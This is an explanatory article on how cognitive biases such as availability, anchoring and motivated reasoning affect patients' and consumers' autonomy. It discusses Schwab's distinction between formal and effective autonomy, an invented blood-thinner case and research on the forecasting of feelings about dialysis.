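# How cognitive biases and heuristics threaten autonomous decisions in health care and consumer markets

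## Autonomy, consent and mental shortcuts: the basic ideas

People are autonomous to the extent that they govern themselves, deciding and acting by their own values and reasons. Medicine and consumer markets both depend on autonomy. A surgeon may operate because the patient agreed, and a lender may collect because the borrower signed. In both settings, the usual worries are that the person knew too little, lacked the mental abilities to decide, or gave in to pressure. Since the 1970s, psychologists have added the worry that people make many judgements and choices using mental shortcuts, which mostly serve them well but also mislead them in predictable ways. Someone informed, competent and uncoerced may therefore still choose against what they want. The bioethicist A. P. Schwab described such people as having formal autonomy without effective autonomy.

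### Autonomous action

The word *autonomy* joins the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law or rule), and it originally described city-states that governed themselves. Philosophers disagree about what it means for a person to be autonomous. Immanuel Kant tied autonomy to the moral law that reason prescribes, and saw acting from mere desire as its opposite. Pugh (2020) explains in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics* that most bioethicists instead follow John Stuart Mill and ask whether people direct their decisions by their own desires, free of other people's control. On that view, an autonomous choice can be selfish or unwise.

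The dominant test of autonomy in medical ethics comes from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* makes respect for autonomy one of its four basic principles. In the chapter *Respect for Autonomy*, they count an action as autonomous when a person performs it intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences that determine it. An act is intentional if it matches the person's plan. Signing the wrong form by accident is therefore unintentional, but agreeing to surgery while wishing it were unnecessary is intentional. An act is either intentional or not, but understanding and freedom from control come in degrees. Beauchamp and Childress require only a substantial degree of each, since people rarely if ever act with full understanding and no influence, and the threshold they set varies with the kind of decision. Control can come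 from outside, through coercion or manipulation, or from within, as in some mental illness.

They apply the test to actions, not to whole persons. A capable adult who signs a consent form without reading it has not autonomously authorised the procedure, although she may have autonomously chosen to trust her doctor. A legally incompetent patient in a mental institution may still autonomously choose a meal or refuse a drug.

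The standard test of autonomy is deliberately modest. Beauchamp and Childress start from the premise that the everyday choices of generally competent people are autonomous, and they reject any theory that ordinary people would mostly fail. Pugh warns that a theory that demands too much strips people of authority over their own lives, while one that demands too little gives that authority to harmful decisions that do not deserve it. He finds the standard test weakest on control, because it lists coercion, manipulation and addiction as controlling without explaining what they have in common. Love can determine what a person does just as firmly without making the act any less their own. This gap matters for mental shortcuts, which are not threats, lies or illnesses. Whether a shortcut spoils understanding also depends on how much understanding the test requires. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in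 the chapter *Autonomy* of *A Theory of Bioethics*, add the condition that the person decided, or could have decided, in the light of their own values. Someone who was able to consult their values but never did so can therefore satisfy it.

The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin look instead at how people regard their own desires. In an example Pugh adapts from Frankfurt, Jane takes drugs, knowing that the habit will destroy the career and marriage she values, and feels alienated from what she does each time. She knows what she is doing and nobody forces her, yet the desire that moves her seems not to be hers. Dworkin defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires (such as wanting a drink) and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values (such as wanting to be sober). On accounts of this type, a desire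 is a person's own if the person endorses it on reflection. Beauchamp and Childress would also call Jane's addiction a controlling influence, but accounts based on reflective endorsement offer a reason why it is one.

They also object to this idea. A strong craving can itself cause a person to endorse it, so higher-level endorsement doesn't prove that a choice is autonomous. People also rarely reflect on their taste in snack foods, yet buying snacks is plainly an autonomous choice. They also cite the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska's example of a patient who has long rejected invasive treatment at the end of life but finds, when the time comes, that he cares more about a few extra days than he had thought. His request for treatment contradicts his settled values but may still be autonomous. A mismatch between people's choices and the values they stated earlier is therefore, on its own, weak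 evidence that the choice was not autonomous.

### Consent and contract

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* defines the term as shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone with decision-making capacity, meaning the abilities a patient needs to be entitled to decide. A doctor may not carry out a substantial intervention, even a beneficial one, on a capable adult without such consent unless other people are in serious danger. During the twentieth century this doctrine replaced a medical ethos in which the doctor knew best. Autonomy became its leading justification from the 1970s, largely through Beauchamp, Childress and their colleagues. The standard example is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a life-saving blood transfusion on religious grounds. The transfusion would be better for his health, but the doctor may not give it because the patient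 has authority over his own life.

DeGrazia and Millum distinguish two ways in which autonomy matters. As an ability, it is good for people and helps them pursue their own interests. As sovereignty, it gives them a right to decide, even badly. They quote the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom self-rule requires "a right to err, to be mistaken, to decide foolishly". In a well-known English judgment, Lord Donaldson similarly held that a competent patient may refuse treatment whether the reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". Biased choices are hard to deal with because helping people pursue their interests can conflict with respecting their right to decide. A doctor who overrides a patient's mistake may bring about what the patient really wants but still wrong the patient by violating that right.

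Consent rules sometimes protect decisions that are not autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who refuses a safe, urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there is no time left to convince him. His decision is not autonomous because he lacks understanding, yet medical practice forbids operating on him by force. Some philosophers conclude that the consent requirement rests at least partly on other grounds, such as bodily integrity, trust in doctors and the prevention of abuse. So even proof that a bias had prevented someone from understanding a decision would not by itself entitle anyone to overrule a refusal.

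Freedom of contract is the legal principle that adults may bind themselves on whatever terms they agree, and that courts will enforce the bargain without asking whether it was wise. As with consent, the justification is that the person chose to be bound. Contract law therefore releases people from agreements they made under duress, through fraud or without mental capacity, defects that correspond closely to failures of the conditions for autonomous action. It requires much less understanding than medical ethics does, since courts generally hold customers to contracts they signed and never read. A separate encyclopedia article on the law of consent in health care, also titled *Informed Consent*, links the rise of both consent and the individual's right to shape their own life in English common law to the movement from feudalism to individualism. The same development raised the question of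 when the law should protect people from their own "folly", and lawyers have argued over it ever since.

### Heuristics and biases

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that uses little information to reach a judgement or choice. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman popularised the term. By their own account (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), their work began in 1969 with a conversation about errors of judgement. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), the paper that made their research famous, opens with an example from eyesight. People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it. This rule has some validity, because nearer things look sharper in any given scene, but it leads people to overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on very clear days. The predictable errors that a heuristic produces are called biases.

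Tversky and Kahneman argued that people estimate probabilities and quantities in much the same manner, and described three heuristics.

Availability is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. For example, a person may estimate the risk of a heart attack in middle age by recalling cases among their acquaintances. This often works because frequent things are usually easier to remember, but it can mislead because vivid and recent events are easy to remember too.

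People using the representativeness heuristic judge how likely something is to belong to a class by how closely it resembles a typical member. Participants who read a description of Steve, a shy, tidy man with a passion for detail, thought he was likely to be a librarian. They ignored that farmers far outnumber librarians.

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate too close to its starting point. In one experiment, researchers spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether African countries made up more or less than the percentage of United Nations members shown on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent when the wheel landed on 10 and 45 per cent when it landed on 65.

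Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the anchoring effect, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Trained researchers made similar errors when they relied on intuition, and doctors do too. Amoretti and Lalumera (2026), in *Clarifying the muddle*, note that researchers have identified more than a hundred cognitive biases in medicine, and give the example of a physician who overdiagnoses a condition because a recent case is fresh in their memory. These errors do not make shortcuts bad in general. Tversky and Kahneman called them "quite useful", and other psychologists have gone further, defending them as good tools for making decisions under uncertainty.

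A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard, so a pattern of behaviour is biased only relative to that standard. In another of the 1974 experiments, participants read short personality sketches that the experimenters said they had drawn at random from a group of 100 professionals. The experimenters told one set of participants that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told the other set the reverse. The standard here is Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief. Under this rule, the odds that a sketch describes an engineer equal the odds before reading it (70 to 30, or 30 to 70) multiplied by a factor for how much better the sketch fits an engineer than a lawyer. That factor is the same for both sets of participants, so the odds for any given sketch should be about 5.44 times as high in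 the first set ((70/30) ÷ (30/70)). The two sets gave essentially the same probabilities, which is a bias because it departs from Bayes' rule.

Probability theory is one of several standards for judging whether people reason well. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the use of logic as a standard of human rationality to antiquity, and the use of probability theory and decision theory to the seventeenth century. Another standard is the person's own goals, by which a habit of choosing is biased if it regularly leads people away from what they want. These standards can give different results. Suppose a patient believes that a one-in-a-thousand complication is quite likely, and refuses an operation. Her belief is badly wrong by the standard of probability. But if she would also have refused knowing the true figure, because she wants no surgery at any level of risk, the error did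 not harm her by the standard of her own goals. For questions about autonomy, the person's goals matter more than the other standards, but they are much harder for an outsider to check.

Tversky and Kahneman faced a version of this difficulty. Some theorists held that a person's probability judgements need only be consistent with one another. Tversky and Kahneman replied that a gambler who thinks tails more likely after every run of heads can meet that requirement while contradicting the gambler's own belief that earlier tosses don't affect later ones. They wanted judgements to fit everything else the person believes, and admitted that no simple formal procedure could test for this.

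In *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, whether in coins, referees or beliefs. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* thinks this covers too much. Someone who commits the same logical fallacy every time systematically departs from the rules of logic, but most people would call that person mistaken, not biased. The objection is fair as a point about ordinary English, but psychologists use the word more broadly, and in their sense a regular fallacy is a bias.

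### Choice architecture and nudges

Many of these effects depend on how a choice is presented. Choice architecture is the way options are worded, ordered and preset. Hospital forms and supermarket shelves both have one, even if nobody planned it. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term, defined a nudge as any feature of the choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing people's economic incentives. Bans and heavy taxes are therefore not nudges. DeGrazia and Millum's examples from health care include describing a cancer treatment by its survival rate rather than its death rate, which makes patients more likely to accept it, and attaching photographs of patients to X-rays so that radiologists read them more carefully. The definition does not mention bias. A default, the option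 people get by doing nothing, may work because they are inattentive, while the photographs seem to work by making radiologists pay more attention.

Beauchamp and Childress discuss a default that bears on consent. In 2006 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended that health care settings test patients for HIV as part of routine care unless the patient declined. Earlier policy had required patients to specifically agree to the test. The agency expected the change to reach many people who did not know they carried the virus, whose number it estimated at more than 236,000 for 2008. One AIDS activist protested that the result was "not informed consent, and it is not even consent". Beauchamp and Childress think that an opt-out policy can be justified here, and that it is better still if staff tell patients about the test and leave them free to refuse it.

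## Formal and effective autonomy: what the distinction says

Schwab developed a new conception of autonomy focused on people who pass the standard test for autonomy but still choose against what they want. Other philosophers have since analyzed the same problem in different ways.

### Schwab's argument

Schwab (2006), in *Formal and effective autonomy in healthcare*, distinguishes formal from effective autonomy. People have formal autonomy if they meet the conditions set by existing philosophical accounts. On Dworkin's account, for instance, patients who want to stay mobile hold that desire autonomously if they still accept it after reflecting on it critically. Drawing on research on heuristics and biases, Schwab argues that people's decisions commonly fail to correspond to their desires, because of biases that arise from bounded cognition (the limits on how much anyone can notice, remember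 and work out). People with formal autonomy may therefore lack effective autonomy, since their decisions may have come "uncoupled" from their autonomous desires. Schwab concludes that anyone who values patients' autonomy must look beyond the existing accounts to the background conditions of human decision making.

A single informed, competent patient whom a bias led to the wrong option would show that such a gap can exist. How often this happens is harder to say, and the famous experiments of the 1970s don't settle it. In one of them, people watched a wheel of fortune and then misjudged African membership of the United Nations, but they did not choose against anything they wanted. To support Schwab's word "commonly", studies would need to record both what people chose and what they wanted.

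The size of the gap between formal and effective autonomy also depends on the account of autonomy one starts from. If autonomy required patients to weigh risks accurately, many of Schwab's formally autonomous patients would not be autonomous at all, and the gap would nearly close. But ordinary people often misjudge risks, so this would be the kind of overdemanding theory that Pugh warns against. Schwab's approach avoids this problem by keeping the modest test to settle whose decision it is and using effective autonomy to describe how well the decision serves the person who makes it.

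Other critics would rather change the test. Walker (2008), in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, argues that the notion of autonomy commonly used in medical ethics fails to identify actions and choices that are not autonomous. One of her examples, retold by Pugh, is Desiree, who has an impulsive desire for cosmetic surgery but firmly believes the practice is immoral. Desiree can understand what the operation involves and intend to have it without anyone pressing her, so she passes the standard test if the impulse does not count as a controlling influence. She fails Dworkin's test because she rejects the desire that moves her. She therefore has formal autonomy without effective autonomy on the first account, and neither on the second.

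### One patient, four decisions

An invented case illustrates the distinction. Ruth is 74 and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. Her mother lived for nine years after a severe stroke, and Ruth wants above all to avoid one. Her doctor offers her a blood thinner, which makes clots less likely. In this example, the drug lowers the yearly risk of a stroke in patients like her from 5 in 100 to 2 in 100, and adds 1 in 100 to the yearly risk of serious bleeding. Ruth repeats these figures correctly and agrees that they apply to her. But last month a neighbour taking the same drug nearly died of a stomach bleed, and Ruth thinks of it whenever she looks at the tablets. A bleed now feels much more likely to her than a stroke, and she refuses the drug.

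Nobody has lied to Ruth or pressured her. She means to refuse the drug, and she understands the facts about as well as most patients do. If asked, she would say that she would far rather have a bleed than a stroke. The drug is clearly the better option for her, since it prevents three strokes for every serious bleed it causes, but the availability heuristic has led her to refuse it.

A person cannot have effective autonomy without formal autonomy, so the table sets the conditions of formal autonomy against whether Ruth's decision matches her strongest wish.

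| | Her decision matches her strongest wish | Her decision works against her strongest wish |
|---|---|---|
| **She meets the conditions of formal autonomy** | She weighs the figures and takes the drug because she wants to avoid a stroke. She has effective autonomy. | She knows the figures but refuses because her neighbour's bleed makes bleeding feel likelier than a stroke. She has formal autonomy only. |
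| **She does not meet them** | She takes the tablets in the belief that they are vitamins. Her choice is uninformed but lucky. | She refuses the tablets in the belief that they are for indigestion. She has neither kind of autonomy. |

The Ruth who thinks she is taking vitamins gets the protection she wants, but her wish to avoid a stroke played no part in her choice. She would have taken real vitamins just as readily. A decision can therefore match a person's desires without being effectively autonomous.

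Someone who meets the formal conditions can also gain effective autonomy by luck. Suppose the neighbour had suffered a stroke instead of a bleed. The same shortcut would have made strokes seem more likely than they are, and Ruth would have accepted the drug. Her decision would match her strongest wish, so by the definition she would have effective autonomy, although she would have reasoned no better than when she refused. One response is to accept that effective autonomy sometimes depends on luck. Another is to require that the decision depend on the desire, so that Ruth would have chosen differently if she had wanted something else or if the risks had been different. The stricter requirement fits the idea of self-government better and suits Schwab's image of decisions coupled to desires, but it is harder to meet and much harder for anyone else to check.

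Ruth may instead have refused because her values changed. She may have sat by her neighbour's hospital bed, seen what a serious bleed does to a person, and come to dread it more than a stroke. Her refusal could then match what she now wants. Jaworska's patient changed in a similar way when he found at the end of his life that he wanted a few more days. Ruth says "no" in either case, so the doctor has to ask her which outcome she fears more to tell which explanation is right.

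### Levy's two routes

Schwab's distinction shows that people's decisions can fail to match their desires, but it does little to explain how. In *Forced to be free?*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2012) takes the core of autonomy to be self-rule, which requires both that nobody else rules a person and that she can shape her life by her own values, projects and idea of what is good. He describes how faults in human reasoning interfere with this ability, either by making people misapply their values or by letting attitudes that are not their values drive what they do.

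People misapply their values when they are under what Levy calls a cognitive illusion, which makes them misperceive their own circumstances much as a visual illusion makes them misperceive an object. They act on their own values, but their actions won't advance their goals as they expect, because the world is not as they believe it to be. Ruth's values, for example, are in good order, but she misjudges how likely a bleed is.

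Other failures involve no mistake about the facts. Levy describes a patient who goes to the doctor intending to have a blood test but cannot face the needle. People who are tired, stressed or distracted also become more open to temptation and to attitudes they absorbed from their culture without ever endorsing them. Levy accepts that such attitudes belong to the person in some sense, but denies that they are the person's values. Ruth might judge the risks correctly, want the drug and ask for it, yet be unable to bring herself to swallow the tablets. Better information would not help her.

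The two kinds of failure can overlap, because an attitude that someone does not endorse may also distort how they see their situation and so create an illusion. They also do not correspond exactly to Schwab's categories. If Ruth is wrong about the likelihood of a bleed, she still endorses her wish to avoid a stroke, and the mistake affects only her decision. Most philosophers could therefore still call the wish autonomous. If instead a dread that she rejects stops her from taking the tablets, philosophers who follow Frankfurt or Dworkin would say that the desire moving her is not her own, so her formal autonomy would be in doubt as well. Levy concludes that doctors should sometimes challenge patients' choices but leave the final decision to them.

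### Four dimensions and two

The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby (2016) sets out a broader framework in *Biases and Heuristics in Decision Making and Their Impact on Autonomy*, which analyses how biases affect four dimensions of autonomy: understanding, intentionality, the absence of alienating or controlling influence, and the match between formally autonomous preferences or decisions and actual choices or actions. The first two come from the standard test. The third adds alienation, the sense that a motive is not one's own, to the usual concern with control. Schwab found the fourth missing from earlier accounts.

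In this framework, biases can harm formal autonomy directly, as well as disconnect decisions from desires that are already autonomous. A patient who insists, whatever her doctor tells her, that most people on blood thinners bleed to death lacks understanding. A patient who has a test only because she never noticed that she could decline it may not have formed any intention about it. Both patients lack formal autonomy, and a doctor who wanted to help would have to explain the risks to the first and tell the second that she can decline the test.

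The match can fail in two places. Ruth may make a choice that doesn't match her preference, such as refusing the drug, or she may decide to take it and then leave the prescription in a drawer for six months. Schwab's essay is about decisions that fail to correspond to desires, so the forgotten prescription is a slightly different problem, which a consent form is even less likely to catch. Felsen, Niker and Reiner (2016), in *Pre-Authorization*, welcomed Blumenthal-Barby's framework but objected that it deals only with the threat from heuristics, when some heuristics may promote autonomy.

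Pugh's theory centers on the distinction between a decisional and a practical dimension of autonomy. The decisional dimension concerns whether people make their own decisions, and it has a cognitive element (their beliefs and understanding) and a reflective element (whether they endorse the desire that moves them). The practical dimension concerns whether they can act on their decisions. Disease, the law or the lack of a necessary ability can prevent this. For example, Pugh argues that a ban on euthanasia severely undermines the autonomy of terminally ill people who have decision-making capacity and wish to end their suffering.

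For the study of bias, the most useful part of Pugh's theory is his account of which false beliefs undermine autonomy. Everyone holds some false beliefs, so not all of them can undermine it. In one of his examples, Sheila is thirsty and drinks a glass of contaminated water from her kitchen tap, with no reason to suspect that anything is wrong with it. Her belief is reasonable and she endorses her desire, but her mistake about the water disconnects her action from her goal. Pugh contrasts this with a patient who consents to a treatment in the belief that a side effect with a risk below 1 per cent will not occur. The side effect does occur, but the patient's mistake does not make the consent any less autonomous.

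To separate the two, Pugh considers nearby possible worlds, which are situations that could easily have arisen instead. If the person achieves their goal in one of these worlds while holding the same beliefs, the false belief did not cause the actual failure. The unlucky patient succeeds in many of them, since the side effect usually does not occur. Sheila succeeds in none, because contaminated water cannot safely quench her thirst. Pugh concludes that her ignorance undermines her autonomy.

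The test, awkwardly, does not count Ruth's misjudgement against her autonomy. Of every 100 patients like her who refuse the drug, 95 will get through the year without a stroke, so there are plenty of nearby worlds in which she refuses and still achieves her goal. Most medical choices are like this, because treatments usually change the odds without settling the result. Pugh offers the test only as one sufficient sign of lost autonomy, and says that ignorance of a procedure's risks might undermine autonomy even when the test does not apply.

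Describing Ruth's aim more exactly avoids the difficulty. If she wants to make a stroke as unlikely as she reasonably can, refusing the drug fails to achieve this in every nearby world. In discussing Sheila, Pugh stresses that such judgements depend on how precisely one describes what the person is doing. On the more exact description, Ruth's mistake damages her decisional autonomy. Pugh would then say that she falls short of the conditions for an autonomous decision, whereas Schwab would say that she meets them but lacks effective autonomy. They disagree mostly about how to classify the mistake, but the classification matters to anyone who thinks that only autonomous decisions have a claim to respect.

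### Other meanings of "formal autonomy"

Some writers use "formal autonomy" in a much thinner sense. The pharmacologist André Bacchi (2026), in *Patients can't have true autonomy in health without access to good information*, defines it as the legal and ethical right to make one's own decisions. He contrasts it with "substantial autonomy", the ability to make informed, considered choices in line with one's values. He gives the example of his driving licence, which entitles him to ride a motorcycle, although he has not ridden one since his practical test in 2007 and could not do so safely.

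Ruth has formal autonomy in all four boxes of the table in Bacchi's sense, even when she thinks the tablets are vitamins, but in only two in Schwab's sense. Confusing the two meanings makes the problem look easier than it is. Bacchi is mainly concerned with people who refuse vaccines or choose worthless therapies because of false information, and recommends accurate information, time to deliberate and a structured conversation with a clinician. These measures might help Ruth too, but she already has accurate information, and her difficulty is with how she uses it.

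*"Nudge" in the clinical consultation*, a discussion of nudging by doctors, uses "effective" in a different sense, contrasting the "nominal" freedom of choice that people have under opt-out schemes with their "effective" freedom. People are free to leave an opt-out organ donation scheme, for example, but few do, because they tend to stick with the default. That contrast is about whether people make use of an option, whereas Schwab's is about whether their decisions fit their desires. Someone who would have signed up as a donor anyway, but stays in the scheme out of inertia, still ends up where they wanted to be.

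### Success, welfare and rationality

Effective autonomy does not simply mean getting what one wants. Pugh quotes the philosopher John Christman, who denies that autonomy can require the ability to act successfully and as planned. Christman thinks obstacles that prevent people from completing their plans, as often happens, make them less free but not less autonomous. If effective autonomy meant success, a careful patient who died of a rare complication would have failed to govern her own life, which is absurd.

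But Schwab compares people's desires with their decisions, not with outcomes. If Ruth takes the drug and is one of the 2 in 100 who still have a stroke that year, her decision was right by her own standards. If she refuses it and dies at 95 without ever having a stroke, she got what she wanted, but her decision was a bad way of pursuing it. Pugh similarly replies to Christman that autonomous people need not succeed, but that certain obstacles, including some false beliefs, must not make success impossible for them. White (2013), in *Understanding the Relationship Between Autonomy and Informed Consent*, notes that most philosophers see autonomy as, at its core, steering the direction of one's life, which someone can do well and still have a bad outcome through bad luck.

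Effective autonomy also differs from welfare. Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood because their faith matters more to them than survival make decisions that fit their deepest commitments, but they may die as a result. Welfare can also increase without effective autonomy. If Ruth's doctor secretly mixed the drug into her food, she would be better protected against the thing she most fears, but she would have decided nothing. This holds even if welfare consists in getting what one wants, because her strongest wish would come true without her having any part in it. Levy insists that his proposals would increase patients' effective autonomy without sacrificing autonomy for welfare. Blumenthal-Barby's later book, *Good Ethics and Bad Choices*, also lists autonomy, decision quality and well-being separately in the title of its chapter on bad decisions.

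In practice the line is easier to cross than these examples suggest. Levy would allow counsellors to tell patients that a choice conflicts with "primary goods", the philosopher John Rawls's term for things that every rational person can be presumed to want. Levy's medical examples include health, the absence of suffering and length of life. He says clinicians should respect a competent patient's unusual values, such as a religious commitment that outranks survival. But a counsellor who assumes that everyone wants a longer life starts with a view about welfare and leaves the patient to correct it. If a patient would give up several years of life to stay independent, the counsellor may treat her considered choice as a mistake.

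The objection that effective autonomy is simply rationality has more truth in it. The legal scholars John Coggon and José Miola, whom *Patient autonomy, clinical decision making, and the Phenomenological reduction* quotes, say that exercising autonomy requires the effective use of reason. They judge this by the soundness of a patient's reasoning "given her own values". That is close to instrumental rationality, which means choosing suitable means to one's ends. In Ruth's case, effective autonomy differs little from instrumental rationality, because she would have effective autonomy if she reasoned better about how to avoid a stroke.

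Sheila's case shows that sound reasoning and effective autonomy can differ, because she reasons faultlessly and still drinks something that does not serve her purpose. Conversely, the patient in the earlier example wildly overestimates the risk of a complication, but her refusal of surgery fits what she wants because she would refuse at any level of risk. Someone could also reason perfectly from desires that another person had implanted by manipulation, and would then be rational without even formal autonomy. So the best reply grants that sound reasoning is usually a large part of effective autonomy, and adds that the desires it serves must be the person's own.

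The label also matters because doctors have a duty to respect and support their patients' autonomy, but no general duty to make them more rational. If Ruth's refusal leaves her less in control of her own life, a doctor who asks why she is so afraid of bleeding is supporting her autonomy, which the consent requirement also protects. But someone who claims to know what Ruth really wants could invoke her autonomy as a reason to overrule her. Levy's title alludes to Rousseau's remark that people may be forced to be free, and Levy rejects any version of that idea that imposes a particular view of the good life.

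Knowing what someone really wants is difficult, partly because people care about means as well as ends. In *The Patient's Piece of the Informed Consent Pie* (2008), Schwab recalls asking his family doctor for a drug to help him stop smoking. The doctor gave him a list of support groups. Schwab said he was not a support-group person, but the doctor told him to try one anyway. Both wanted Schwab to quit, but the doctor was dictating the method. Even if support groups had offered better odds of quitting, choosing the drug would not necessarily have been a failure of effective autonomy, since Schwab also wanted to avoid support groups.

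Ruth too has other desires. She may hate taking daily tablets or dread the monitoring, and avoiding them could matter more to her than a modest fall in her risk of stroke. Her choice has to match her desires as a whole, weighted as she would weight them, and most patients have never worked that out. In *Comparative Risk*, a reply to Blumenthal-Barby, Schwartz warns that it is often impossible to tell whether a heuristic has harmed or helped a decision, because human thought is complex and one shortcut can counteract another. Ruth's fear of bleeding, for example, might be offsetting an exaggerated fear of strokes that came from her mother's illness.

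## Biases that distort what people believe about their options

A choice depends on what a person wants and on what they believe each option will lead to. The cognitive illusions that Levy describes distort only the beliefs, as when Ruth refused the blood thinner. Patients and consumers can also be wrong about how strong the evidence for a treatment is, how an illness would make them feel, how bad a past procedure was, or what a purchase will cost. Psychologists and economists have studied all these errors, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

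### Misjudged probability

A woman whose doctor gives her a numerical estimate of her breast cancer risk may not store the number at all, according to fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of how people remember and use information. Instead, she decides by a simplified impression, or gist, such as "high risk". Brown and Salmon (2018), in *Reconciling the theory and reality of shared decision-making*, apply the theory to cancer care. Feelings help to form the gist, because people infer the size of a risk from how much they dread it (the affect heuristic). Examples that come easily to mind, such as a neighbour's illness, also shape it. A patient can therefore repeat the correct figure her doctor gave her while acting on a belief that is far from it.

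Some false gists seem like common sense. A patient choosing surgery for breast cancer may think that mastectomy, which removes the whole breast, is more likely to save her life than lumpectomy, which removes the tumour, because mastectomy removes more tissue. If that is untrue in her case, she may accept more invasive surgery for no added benefit.

Brown and Salmon do not regard informal reasoning as defective, because in laboratory studies it often leads to better decisions than formal logic, which most people find too demanding to apply well. But informal reasoning makes errors harder to identify, since a belief such as "I have a real chance of cancer" contains no number to check, unlike an estimate of 40 per cent. They therefore want clinicians to ask patients how they reached a decision and to judge whether the beliefs behind it are reasonable in the circumstances. The clinician's judgement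 is also open to bias.

### Motivated reasoning

People tend to find fault with evidence whose conclusion they dislike. Levy describes a classic experiment in which the psychologist Charles Lord and colleagues gave participants two invented studies of whether capital punishment deters crime. One study compared states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared the same states before and after they introduced it. For half of the participants, the first study supported deterrence and the second opposed it, and for the other half the results were reversed. Participants criticised whichever method had produced the result they disliked. They also held their original views more strongly after reading the two studies, although the evidence favoured neither side.

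When people read mixed evidence, they search the unwelcome half for flaws and accept the rest with little scrutiny, so they end up with a false belief about how strong the case is on each side. A patient who dreads surgery could read two equally good trials this way and sincerely report that the research is against operating. Checking that she had read both trials would not uncover the problem. However, many people have long-standing loyalties on capital punishment, while a patient with a new diagnosis may have none about the treatments on offer.

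Levy also cites a study of mock news stories containing mistakes, such as the claim that searchers had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Readers who also received an authoritative correction believed the false claim more than those who did not, and the effect was greatest among the most partisan. If this "backfire effect" were common, it would seriously threaten informed consent, because a doctor who corrected a patient's mistake might entrench it.

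Later research has found little evidence that correcting a false belief strengthens it. The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) looked for this backfire effect in a much larger series of experiments on many political issues and found almost none. Corrections generally moved people towards the facts, even when the facts reflected badly on their own side. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three large survey experiments, one of them on capital punishment, and found little sign that people harden their views when they read unwelcome evidence. People may still give such evidence too little weight, but a doctor has good reason to expect a clear correction to help.

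The theory of ego depletion holds that self-control draws on a limited mental resource, so people who have just resisted a temptation or made a string of hard decisions have less of it left. This seemed to explain why exhausted patients might choose badly, but two replications across many laboratories, led by Martin Hagger (2016) and Kathleen Vohs (2021), found effects close to zero. Tired patients may still struggle to take in what a doctor tells them, but there is little reason to think that a long consultation uses up their willpower.

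### Wrong forecasts of future feelings

Affective forecasting means predicting how one will feel in a future situation. Patients do it whenever a treatment would change how they live. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) note that people deciding what to aim for need to predict the intensity and duration of their feelings, as well as whether those feelings will be good or bad. The tendency to overestimate intensity and duration is called the impact bias. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists related errors, including projection bias, the tendency to exaggerate how closely one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones.

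People predict how they would feel after an event, such as going on dialysis, by imagining it. One explanation for their errors is that they think about what would change, such as the hours attached to a machine, and forget the friends, meals and television programmes that would stay the same. Another is that they overlook their own ability to cope. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) showed this in six studies in *Immune Neglect*. They call the mental processes that soften bad feelings the "psychological immune system", and argue that people are mostly unaware of it and so expect to be unhappy for longer than they will be.

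*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared people's predictions of mood with the moods they reported day to day. The researchers recruited 49 patients on haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, usually for about three hours three times a week. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a palmtop computer that beeped at random moments during the day, prompting them to rate how they had just been feeling from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Afterwards, they recalled their mood during the week and estimated how they would feel living the life of a dialysis patient who was described to them. The patients also estimated how they would feel if they had never had kidney disease.

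| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

Healthy people thought that dialysis would make their average mood unpleasant, but the patients' average mood was clearly pleasant. The difference between the two groups' measured moods was not statistically significant. The study had a good chance of detecting a gap of 0.23, so a smaller one may exist, but the healthy people had predicted a fall of about 1.2. The patients also wrongly believed that without kidney disease they would be much happier, and happier than the healthy people actually were.

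Only 35 per cent of the eligible patients agreed to take part, so the sample may have left out gloomier patients. To check this, the researchers gave a short questionnaire to most of those who declined, and their average mood was 0.74. Patients may also use the scale differently, calling a moment "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues doubted this but could not rule it out. The patients had been on dialysis for more than three years on average, so the results cannot show what the first weeks are like.

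#### Correcting the forecast

Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson (2005) tested two exercises meant to improve healthy people's forecasts about disability. People's estimates became more favourable when they thought about how their own feelings had adapted to past events, but not when they thought about the many parts of life that a disability would leave unchanged. This suggests that people misjudge disability mainly because they neglect adaptation, and less because they focus narrowly on what a disability would change. Riis and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that count against the narrow-focus explanation.

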